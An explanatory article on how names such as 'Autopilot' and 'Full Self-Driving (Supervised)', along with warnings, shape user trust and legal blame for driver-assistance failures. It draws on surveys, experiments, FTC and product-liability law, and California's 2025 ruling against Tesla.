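# How product names and labels allocate blame for AI failures

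## How a label can shift responsibility

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems give them names such as "Autopilot" or "assistant" and add qualifiers and notices such as "beta" or "can make mistakes". Users judge how far to rely on a system from these words. Regulators treat them as claims about the product, and courts use them as evidence when deciding who must pay for the damage a failed system caused. Because the company writes most of these words, it has some influence over who is blamed, though the law limits that influence in several ways.

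Tesla tells drivers both that its driver-assistance software drives for them and that they are responsible for the car. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla describes the system under the heading "Drives for You", and the driver starts it by tapping a button marked "Start Self-Driving". On the same page, Tesla writes, "You are responsible for the speed and control of your vehicle at all times". In the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, it requires a "fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action". According to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*, drivers also had to click through a pop-up warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

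The two messages are technically compatible, because a car can do nearly all of the driving while its driver stays responsible for all of it. But if the system runs a red light, the company can cite the notice and an injured person's lawyer can cite the name.

### Five kinds of label

"Full Self-Driving" is a capability name, a product name that suggests what the system can do. "(Supervised)" is a supervision qualifier, a word added to a name to show that a person must watch the system. It replaced "Beta", which, like "preview" or "experimental", is a release-stage label that marks a product as unfinished. A role name, such as "assistant", "lawyer" or "therapist", gives the system a human job. A disclaimer is a statement on the screen or in the terms of use that the output may be wrong or that the maker is not responsible for it.

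Each kind reaches three audiences, who want different things from it.

| Label | What a user may conclude | What a regulator may ask | What a court may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability name | The system can manage the task alone | Is that true of the product on sale? | Infer what buyers reasonably expected |
| Role name | The work will be as good as a professional's | Does the seller imply a qualification the system lacks? | Infer what use the maker had in mind |
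| Supervision qualifier | I have to watch it | Does the qualifier correct the name? | Assign fault to a user who looked away |
| Release-stage label | It will have faults | Why is an unfinished product on general sale? | Infer that the maker knew of the faults, or that the user accepted them |
| Disclaimer | I should check the output | Can buyers see and understand it? | Treat it as a warning, a contract term or both |

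Cars at least have a common scale against which to check a name. The engineering body SAE International publishes six levels of driving automation, and *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the education campaign PAVE, explains them in plain words. Level 0 features only warn the driver or help briefly. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the human must supervise constantly and counts as driving even with feet off the pedals. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, but the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car drives itself under limited conditions without requiring the human to take over, and a Level 5 car does so under all conditions.

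The levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describe what designers expect of the human, which may differ from what the human does. Under the taxonomy, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" sounds much like the official name of Level 5, "Full Driving Automation", but Tesla requires drivers to supervise it constantly, which is the driver's duty at Level 2.

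### What the law makes of the words

The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. The FTC (1983) policy statement on deception covers any claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency presumes that safety claims are material. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate text may not make up for a false headline, since a reasonable person may read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A seller whose first contact with a buyer is deceptive can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

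The FTC says in its guidance to advertisers that fine print reading "Diet and exercise required" does not correct the claim "Lose 10 pounds in one week without dieting" in an ad for a diet product. A car sold as self-driving that still needs a driver is a fairly close parallel, and California's motor-vehicle regulator has since challenged Tesla's names on similar grounds. The parallel is not exact, because Tesla puts "(Supervised)" in the name itself rather than in fine print.

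The law tolerates puffery, which is praise so inflated that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. The FTC also will not protect people from every misunderstanding, and its statement gives the example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the agency refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement, because the phrase made the advertisement's other grossly exaggerated claims more believable. A name that describes a specific function, such as "self-driving", is even harder to defend as puffery.

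Advertising law can apply before anyone is hurt. After an injury, the usual route is product liability, where two kinds of claim are relevant. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the maker did not adequately disclose a foreseeable danger. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the product itself was unreasonably dangerous. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, gives two tests that American states use separately or together: whether the danger exceeded what an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the risk of injury outweighed the product's usefulness. A capability name is directly relevant to the consumer-expectations test because it helps form the expectation.

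Whether a good warning excuses a bad design is an old dispute. The Restatements of Torts are summaries of American law that courts often follow. The Second Restatement, from the 1960s, let a seller assume that buyers would read and heed a warning, and treated a product as free of defect if it was safe when they did so. The Third Restatement is stricter. According to the passage quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, a maker who can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than warn about it, if the warning would leave much of the risk in place. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* recounts a Texas case about a man who saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, mounted it anyway and suffered brain damage when the tyre exploded. Other manufacturers used a safer design, and the maker could not rely on its warning alone.

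Under comparative fault, a court also weighs the user's own conduct and divides the damages by each party's share of the blame. A driver with $5 million in injuries who is 75% at fault would collect $1.25 million from the maker, though the rules vary by state. A supervision qualifier helps the maker here because it is evidence that the driver knew of the duty to watch.

A warning tells the user about a danger, while a contractual disclaimer is a term by which the user gives up a claim. In the sample text in FindLaw's *Are Product Liability Disclaimers Effective?*, a company accepts "no liability whatsoever" for the safety of its products. Such a term can bind at most the people who agreed to it, not a pedestrian in the road. Lawyers writing for Chambers think that in AI injury cases, disclaimers and "service" labels lose their practical force long before a verdict, once jurors are asking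 whether the harm was foreseeable and the design reasonable. Their view comes from legal practice and isn't backed by a count of cases.

### The human who absorbs the blame

People also assign blame outside the courtroom, often sooner. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title phrase for a human who takes the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

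Elish's main cases come from heavily automated industries. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of this to certification, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure in the handover can only be the pilot's error. Decades earlier an aviation expert had praised a sister model, the Airbus A320, as smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The rules left responsibility with pilots even though the automation had been promoted as superior to them.

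Blame shifted to the human driver even faster after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within about a week, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system, when active, switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking down, so she bore some of the blame. But her job was to sit idle and then take over in an emergency, which people are bad at.

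Elish does not think the pattern is inevitable. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, because investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the story broke. She picked her cases to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often it occurs. She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but she sees two ways that the first can affect the second. Public perceptions influence official accident reports, and people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights. A supervision qualifier could encourage that belief, since it names the responsible human before anything has gone wrong.

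Liza Dixon, a researcher on human-machine interaction, uses the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and what the technology can do, including how much human supervision it needs, according to her definition as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. In an interview for The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020), she described the result as miscalibrated trust, in which drivers wrongly think they understand the car. That leads to overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. Her examples include Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, which in 2016 advertised an E-Class by asking whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself" and withdrew the campaign after complaints.

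Together, the two ideas imply that overselling gives drivers a reason to stop watching, and that after a crash the public blames them for having stopped.

### What a smaller share of fault is worth

A company can profit from this without intending any of it. In an invented example, a maker has 100,000 users and one serious accident for every 10,000 users, and each accident costs $5 million. The ten accidents cost $50 million, or $500 per user. If courts put 100% of the fault on the maker, it pays the full amount. If the supervision qualifier and the warnings behind it reduce its share to 25%, it pays $12.5 million. The maker saves $37.5 million, or $375 per user, which drivers, their insurers and the victims pay instead.

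If a strong capability name also attracted 10,000 more buyers, each worth $2,000 in profit, the maker would gain $20 million and pay $1.25 million for its 25% share of one additional accident. The name and the qualifier together would leave it about $56 million better off than with neither. How many buyers a name attracts is unclear. The Next Web suggests that Tesla may sell more cars because it oversells them, but offers no figures.

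The smaller share also weakens the case for safety spending. Suppose a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road would cost $100 per car and prevent half of the original ten accidents. It would cost $10 million in total and avoid $25 million in losses. A maker that bears all the losses will install it, but one that bears 25% would save only $6.25 million by spending $10 million, so it has no financial reason to. At a 25% share, the accident rate could also quadruple before the maker's bill returned to $50 million.

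If buyers knew they were taking on $375 of expected losses, they would pay $375 less for the product, and the maker would gain nothing by shifting those losses to them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out this reasoning formally. Consumers compare products by their "full price", the market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear. When consumers know each firm's risk exactly, firms take the right amount of care even without liability. Without that knowledge, firms take too little care unless the law makes them liable, because none can charge extra for precautions that buyers cannot see. Buyers who underestimate the risk also buy too much. If users in the example believed the danger was a fifth of its real size, they would pay only $75 less, and the maker would keep $300 of the $375. A capability name that makes the product seem safer therefore helps the maker keep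 its gain from the qualifier.

### When the user should carry the duty

It can still be right to give the user a duty, and even most of the fault, because many accidents depend on the care both sides take. In Shavell's model, the injurer spends *x* on care, the victim spends *y*, and an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*, *y*), which falls as either spends more. The aim is to minimise the total *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*. If the injurer always pays in full, victims have no financial reason to take care. If courts hold each side to the level of care that minimises the total, both sides will choose that level under comparative fault and several other rules. Shavell credits the proof to John Brown in 1973.

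Suppose, in the same invented market, that attentive supervision costs each driver $50 worth of effort and prevents eight of the ten accidents, while engineering that prevented as many would cost $1,000 per car. Those eight accidents would cost $400 per user, which is more than the supervision but less than the engineering, so a label that makes the driver responsible for watching lowers the cost to everyone. Earlier writers called the party in this position the "least-cost avoider". Shavell cautions that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, which is seldom true of a car and its driver. He also doubts that lawsuits make people drive much more carefully, since drivers already fear injury and criminal penalties. If he is right, shifting more of the liability to drivers does little to make them more attentive.

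The cheapest-care argument also requires that users understand the label and can act on it. They may not understand it when the name suggests one thing and the qualifier another, and the SAE levels give buyers little help because, as Dixon points out, they weren't designed for consumers. Whether users can act on the label depends on the task. A lawyer who reads that a chatbot can make mistakes has time to look up a citation, whether or not such warnings change what people do. A driver may have only a second or two to react after an uneventful hour. Elish cites decades of research in which operators became less alert and lost skill as automation took over more of their work. If such supervisors prevent two accidents out of ten instead of the assumed eight, their supervision is worth $100 per user instead of $400, and the engineering is worth reconsidering.

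TechSpot describes an Uber driver, Hashimi, whose Tesla stopped for two pedestrians he had not noticed, even though he was responsible for catching the system's mistakes. A manufacturer can make supervision easier as well as demand it. Dixon calls driver monitoring "the final step in calibrating trust", and in 2020 she found Tesla's version inadequate because its steering wheel sensor could detect whether the driver was applying force to the wheel, but not whether the driver was looking at the road.

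## What driver-assistance names make people believe

In late 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, tested whether a name alone changes what drivers think is safe. It surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone, chosen to represent the country (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*).

The interviewers asked about five Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, from Audi and Acura. Respondents heard the names without the brands and, according to IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019), learned nothing else about the systems. Each person answered questions about two names drawn at random, so about 800 people judged each one. Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, gives the percentage who thought each activity would be safe while the system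 was running:

| Activity | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68 | 60 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Adjusting the stereo | 58 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Hands off the steering wheel | 48 | 33 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37 | 30 | 37 | 25 | 25 |
| Looking at scenery | 36 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
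| Talking on a cellphone | 34 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| Texting | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Reading | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Watching a video | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Using a laptop or tablet | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Taking a nap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Autopilot" had the highest figure for every activity except taking feet away from the pedals, where "Super Cruise" tied with it. With 800 answers per name, the sampling error on the 48% steering figure is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap on steering. The nap figures represent far fewer people, about 48 for "Autopilot" and 24 for each of the other names.

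The answers about steering also had little to do with how the cars worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, yet only 27% of respondents thought this was safe, compared with 48% for Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel.

Because Teoh assigned the names at random, the differences come from the names and what people already associated with them. He could not separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the effect of its fame. Many respondents may have known that it was Tesla's, while few probably had any idea what "Driving Assistant Plus" was. The survey also compares the names only with each other, so it does not show what people would have thought of an unnamed Level 2 system.

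Tesla objected that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners", as Sumagaysay reported in *Study* (2019), and added that IIHS presumably opposed the name "Automobile" too. Tesla was right about owners, since only 9% to 20% of respondents said they had at least one crash-avoidance technology, and fewer still had driven a car that offered a Level 2 system. IIHS replied that it wanted to know what the names suggest to the general public. Owners' beliefs matter more for crashes, but the general public is a reasonable sample for advertising law, where first impressions count, and surveys of this kind later served as evidence in California's case against Tesla.

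When German regulators called "Autopilot" misleading in 2016, Tesla released an online survey of its German customers and said that 98% of them understood what the system could and could not do (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). This is weak evidence because Tesla was surveying its own customers and released the results during a dispute with a regulator. People are also poor judges of how well they understand these systems, as a more recent British survey found.

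### Adding "(Supervised)"

That survey also tested the supervision qualifier directly. Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026), in *What Does It Mean?*, report what 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 told the polling firm Ipsos in March 2025. The UK's Department for Transport commissioned the work while deciding which words to reserve for cars that really drive themselves. Respondents answered questions about "Full Self-Driving" both with and without "(Supervised)", and about other names. The figures are percentages:

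| Answer | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Some attention needed | 32 | 39 | 35 |
| Full attention needed (correct) | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| Don't know how much attention | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Driver has full legal responsibility (correct) | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| Driver can take hands off the wheel | 32 | 22 | 35 |
| Driver can watch TV on a built-in screen | 18 | 13 | 15 |
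| Driver can use a hand-held phone | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| Driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8 | 5 | 5 |

With the qualifier "(Supervised)", the share of respondents who thought the car needed no attention fell from 12% to 4%. But the share who chose "some attention" rose, and the total who were wrong stayed at 44%. The questionnaire defined "some attention" as being ready to take over in some situations, which is close to the driver's role at Level 3. So some people seem to have understood from "(Supervised)" that the car was not fully autonomous, but not that it was only Level 2.

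The qualifier had a larger effect on questions about particular acts. Wrong answers about steering, screens, phones and sleeping all fell by roughly a third. A milder name with no qualifier did about as well. With "Co-pilot", 22% thought they could take their hands off the wheel, compared with 35% for "Autopilot". Both comparisons may overstate the difference a buyer would notice, because respondents could compare all the names and a buyer may see only one. Moss and colleagues also caution that the answers they scored as correct may not match the law.

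The qualifier made almost no difference to beliefs about legal responsibility. For "Full Self-Driving", 45% said the driver kept full legal responsibility, but only 33% said the driver had to pay full attention. At least 12% of respondents therefore held the driver fully responsible without expecting the driver to pay full attention. People who believe this could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

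Moss and colleagues also asked who was primarily responsible for a minor collision in which a driver using BlueCruise, Ford's system, looks down to answer an urgent text, a coach ahead brakes, and the car bumps into it. Of those surveyed, 64% said the person in the car, 7% the manufacturer and 5% the coach driver, while most of the rest did not know. A similar proportion answered wrongly about a minor collision under Autopilot, so the better-known name did not noticeably shift blame to the maker. Texting is an obvious fault, though, and people might answer differently about a driver who was watching the road but reacted too late.

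People who were more familiar with the technology did not understand it better. Among those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 62% were wrong about how much attention Autopilot needs, compared with 20% of those who were unaware of such cars. People who had driven with at least one assistance feature were also wrong more often than those who had not (50% compared with 34%). Part of the gap is probably because less confident people chose "don't know" instead of guessing. Even so, it is hard to treat owners' confidence as proof that they understand.

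Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, Tesla included, that "self-driving" refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. When members of the British public were asked about "a self-driving car", 57% gave an answer compatible with that meaning, while 31% thought the driver had to pay full attention. Under the FTC's rule on claims with two reasonable meanings, a seller could not defend the name in the United States just by arguing from the 31% that many people no longer take the words literally.

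### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, recruited 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never used a Level 2 system. They did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to learn the system as "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist", from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

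Both versions gave the important safety information and contained nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head, and the video's narrator read the limitations quickly and flatly. The DriveAssist guide showed the driver's hands resting near the wheel and emphasized what the system could not do.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could let go of the wheel and pedals but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. But when Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane or a neighbouring car moving over, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group in all eight that the system would avoid the crash by itself, which it was unlikely to do in most cases. The AutonoDrive group was also more confident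 in the system on 7 of 18 questions about ordinary speed and lane control, and more willing to eat or talk on the phone while driving.

A supervision qualifier reminds drivers that they must watch, which nearly all of these participants already understood, but it does not identify the hazards the system will miss. Sumagaysay notes that after the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, the driver's family said he had known his car was not autonomous. Such knowledge counts against a driver in court, even if the seller presented the system in a way that made watching seem less urgent.

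The participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway while cameras recorded their hands and feet. Over four sampled stretches, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, against 77% for the DriveAssist group. The gap was wider in the first stretch, at 81% to 61%. The AutonoDrive group also had their feet away from the pedals more often, 70% of the time against 54%. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so this behavior reflects confidence in the system rather than misuse of it.

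A better test of safety came near the end of the outward leg, when the system handed back control without notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. But Singer and Jenness had set the limit for an appropriate response at four seconds, and by that measure the groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.22). A researcher sitting beside each driver often told slow ones to take over, which cut off the longest delays, and some participants may have waited for that instruction. The experiment therefore shows that presentation changed how people sat at the controls, but not that it made them slower in an emergency.

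Misconceptions persisted after people drove the car. After the trip, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. Both groups also became more confident in some respects. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% afterwards. The route had given them few chances to discover the mistake, and Singer and Jenness suspect that a smooth trip left people with a good overall opinion of the system. They also describe an earlier simulator experiment in which false beliefs about adaptive cruise control became more accurate with practice.

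It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the name, because the text, pictures and tone changed with it. Recognizing that a name exaggerates may give only limited protection. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, against 11% for "DriveAssist", yet the AutonoDrive group as a whole was still more overconfident. Real buyers also get less help than these volunteers did. Most drivers learn such systems mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), so they have less information to correct whatever the name suggests.

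### When the wording makes little difference

Some labels barely affect people. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 online participants a short text, attributed to experts, about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". The participants then read three scenarios about AI that helps with planning, parking and steering. Only the key word and its derivatives differed between the groups.

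On a five-point scale, the AI's blameworthiness averaged 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. Its accountability averaged 3.47 and 3.53. Neither difference was significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in their confidence about driving with the system. They did differ on two of eight further questions about accepting the technology. People in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to think that such systems would be easy to learn and that they "care about our well-being".

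The result on ease barely reached significance (*p* = 0.048), and with this many comparisons one such result could easily be due to chance. The result on caring was stronger (*p* = 0.003), but participants had just read a definition of "trustworthy AI" which said that such AI should care about ethical norms. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this wording may have produced the effect.

The experiment measured blame directly, which makes the null result useful, but it compared two words of general praise, neither of which tells a driver what the car will do. "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" describe a function, and people can infer from them that they no longer have to do some part of the driving. The study is therefore not evidence that capability names leave blame unchanged.

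### From belief to behaviour

Teoh cautioned that perceptions do not predict what drivers do, but there is some evidence that they affect it. In a German simulator experiment summarised by Singer and Jenness, people who had read material designed to raise their trust in a Level 3 car looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly when they had to take over and crashed more often. However, the experiment tested whole introductions to the car rather than names.

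IIHS later surveyed the people Tesla had said were missing from the telephone survey. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, around 200 for each. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on than when driving unassisted.

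Tesla's objection to the first survey was fair, but owners turned out to have the same problem. The owners' result is hard to reconcile with the 98% in Germany, unless people can understand a system's limits and still be comfortable ignoring them. The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that something like this is possible.

Owners' complacency, however, did not match the impressions the names gave in the telephone survey. Fewer respondents thought they could let go of the wheel with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot" or "ProPILOT Assist", yet among owners, Super Cruise users were the most complacent of the three groups. The obvious explanation is the design, because Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving and the other two did not. Cadillac's television advertisements also showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

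Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist make a closer comparison, since both required hands on the wheel. The gap of 42% to 12% is consistent with the name mattering, and IIHS thinks that marketing probably contributed. But Tesla's owners were mostly male and a quarter of them were under 35, while Nissan's were more evenly spread by sex and age. Nissan's system also let the driver adjust the steering without switching off lane centering, whereas Tesla's lane centering switched off when the driver steered, which may discourage drivers from staying involved in the steering. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to buy a Tesla. A survey of owners who chose their own cars cannot separate these causes.

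In a small study, Volvo drivers became less attentive over time even though their driver-assistance system had a modest name, so the name doesn't explain the change. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month and filmed them using its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist. By the end of the month, the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). These are corrected figures, which IIHS calculated after finding errors in how its staff had coded the footage.

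The name stayed the same from the first day to the last, so it cannot account for the change. Habit can account for it, because each uneventful trip gives a driver another reason to think that watching is unnecessary. Ten volunteers in Massachusetts are too few to measure the size of the effect reliably, and a multiple of 17 can arise from a very low starting point. The researchers also did not give other drivers the same car under a bolder name, so they could not tell whether "Autopilot" would have made people relax sooner or more. The study does show that a modest name is not enough to keep drivers attentive.

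Even attentive drivers can fail to notice when they need to step in. In another experiment in *Knowledge gap*, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard. Most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the cruise control to detect. A short briefing on the icons did not solve this, but it helped people notice when the lane centering had stopped working.

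Makers can counter habit with reminders during the drive, when a name or qualifier read at the dealership has faded from memory. In the owner survey, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a temporary pause with the lockout that follows ignored warnings, but IIHS took the figure as a sign that many had failed to respond to warnings. Most owners who had received attention reminders found them helpful, and once they knew what lockouts were for, most of those surveyed agreed that the feature would make them feel safer.

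## Rulings on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, decided that Tesla had misled the public by calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Buyers who sued over the same technology have had less success. In October 2026 a US appeals court stopped Californian owners from suing as a group, and a court in Seoul dismissed the refund claims of 88 South Korean owners.

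### The California decision

The DMV objected to advertising that Tesla had published since May 2021, mainly on its website. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla used the two names alongside a sentence about short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this or when the DMV announced its decision.

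The DMV's case against Tesla dates back to at least July 2022, although the announcement dates the accusations, the formal charges against Tesla's licences, to November 2023. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the charge against the dealer licence, has a filing stamp from July 2022 and the same case number, 21-02189, as the 2025 decision. The later date may refer to an amended version of the charges.

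Tesla first tried to have the case thrown out. Its lawyers argued at a June 2024 hearing that the advertising could not mislead anyone because Tesla repeatedly disclosed that drivers had to supervise the features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that full self-driving "capabilities" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, not what they could already do. Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge (an official who hears disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate), let the case proceed so the DMV could present its evidence.

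The full hearing ran from July 21 to 25, 2025, and the judge's proposed decision followed on November 20. In the main passage on "Full Self-Driving Capability", which MotorBiscuit quotes from CNBC, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with this feature could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention". The judge found this belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", because the system needed human supervision and the law required it.

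Under the judge's reasoning, a name is misleading if it makes a reasonable person think they can look away for a while, so the DMV did not have to show that people expected to sleep in the back seat. The British and IIHS surveys suggest that many people do think they can look away for a while.

Tesla's disclosures did not work as a defense. Its website said that the features required active supervision, but the DMV had already argued in its 2022 accusation that this notice contradicted the names and did not make them less misleading. The FTC's diet example rests on the same principle, that fine print can add to a headline but cannot reverse it.

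The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars. On December 16 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. It set no deadline for "Full Self-Driving Capability" because Tesla had already replaced that name with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

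According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could comply by either no longer using the name "Autopilot" for its driver-assistance software or confirming that its cars operated without active human monitoring.

Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and in January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada (Electrek, 2026). On February 17, the California DMV announced that there would be no suspension. In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the agency accepted that "(Supervised)" made the need for a driver clear.

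It was a little odd that "Full Self-Driving" remained in use, because it is the bolder claim. "Autopilot" at least has an innocent reading, since an aircraft's autopilot works under a pilot's supervision. Electrek points out that the change also helped Tesla commercially by steering owners who had used Autopilot towards "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Tesla was moving from a one-time price of $8,000 to a subscription of $99 a month.

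Tesla complied with the decision but sued to overturn it in February 2026, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. Tesla had similarly said in December that "not one single customer came forward" to complain.

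The argument has some evidentiary force, because a survey shows what strangers infer from a name, while a Tesla buyer has also seen an order page, a manual and warnings on the car's screen. But the usual test under California's consumer laws is what an advertisement would lead a reasonable person to believe, not whether a particular customer believed it. If the court applies that test, the lack of complaining customers should not decide the case. Warnings that a buyer sees after choosing the product also do not necessarily excuse the advertisement that attracted the buyer.

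### A statute about names

California also has a law specifically about such names. Senate Bill 1398, in force since January 2023, covers Level 2 features on new passenger cars. Makers and dealers may not name or market a feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that it lets the car function as an autonomous vehicle, or that it can do something it cannot. A violation counts as misleading advertising under the state's vehicle code. The law was not yet in force when the DMV filed its first accusations in 2022, so the DMV had to rely on older, general rules against misleading car advertisements.

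The statute also requires the seller to give the buyer a separate notice that names each such feature and describes what it can and cannot do. The seller must give this notice when it delivers the car and again when a software update adds a feature. This duty is independent of the rule on names, so a seller who gives a clear notice still breaks the law if the name is misleading. This removes the defence that Tesla relied on in the DMV case.

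California defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without active physical control or monitoring by a human. Because "(Supervised)" indicates that a human must monitor the car, Tesla can argue that its present name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", complies with the statute. A court could still find that a reasonable person pays more attention to "Full Self-Driving" than to the word in brackets.

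### The buyers' class action

The Californian buyers challenged specific claims about the cars rather than the names. Thomas LoSavio, who represents them, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for the Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving packages. He says he relied on claims that every Tesla already had the hardware needed for full self-driving and that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within about a year.

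To sue on behalf of other buyers, LoSavio had to show that the questions they shared outweighed the questions particular to each, and one question was whether they had all seen Tesla's claims. In the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided that they had probably all seen the hardware claim. Tesla does not buy television or magazine advertising and sells only through its own website and shops. The claim was on the website's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024, and Lin thought almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read Tesla's description of it.

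Tesla answered that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 of them, roughly one in 800, opened the Autopilot page. Lin found this unhelpful because most visitors were not buying Full Self-Driving. Neither side had the relevant figure, which was the share of buyers who saw the page.

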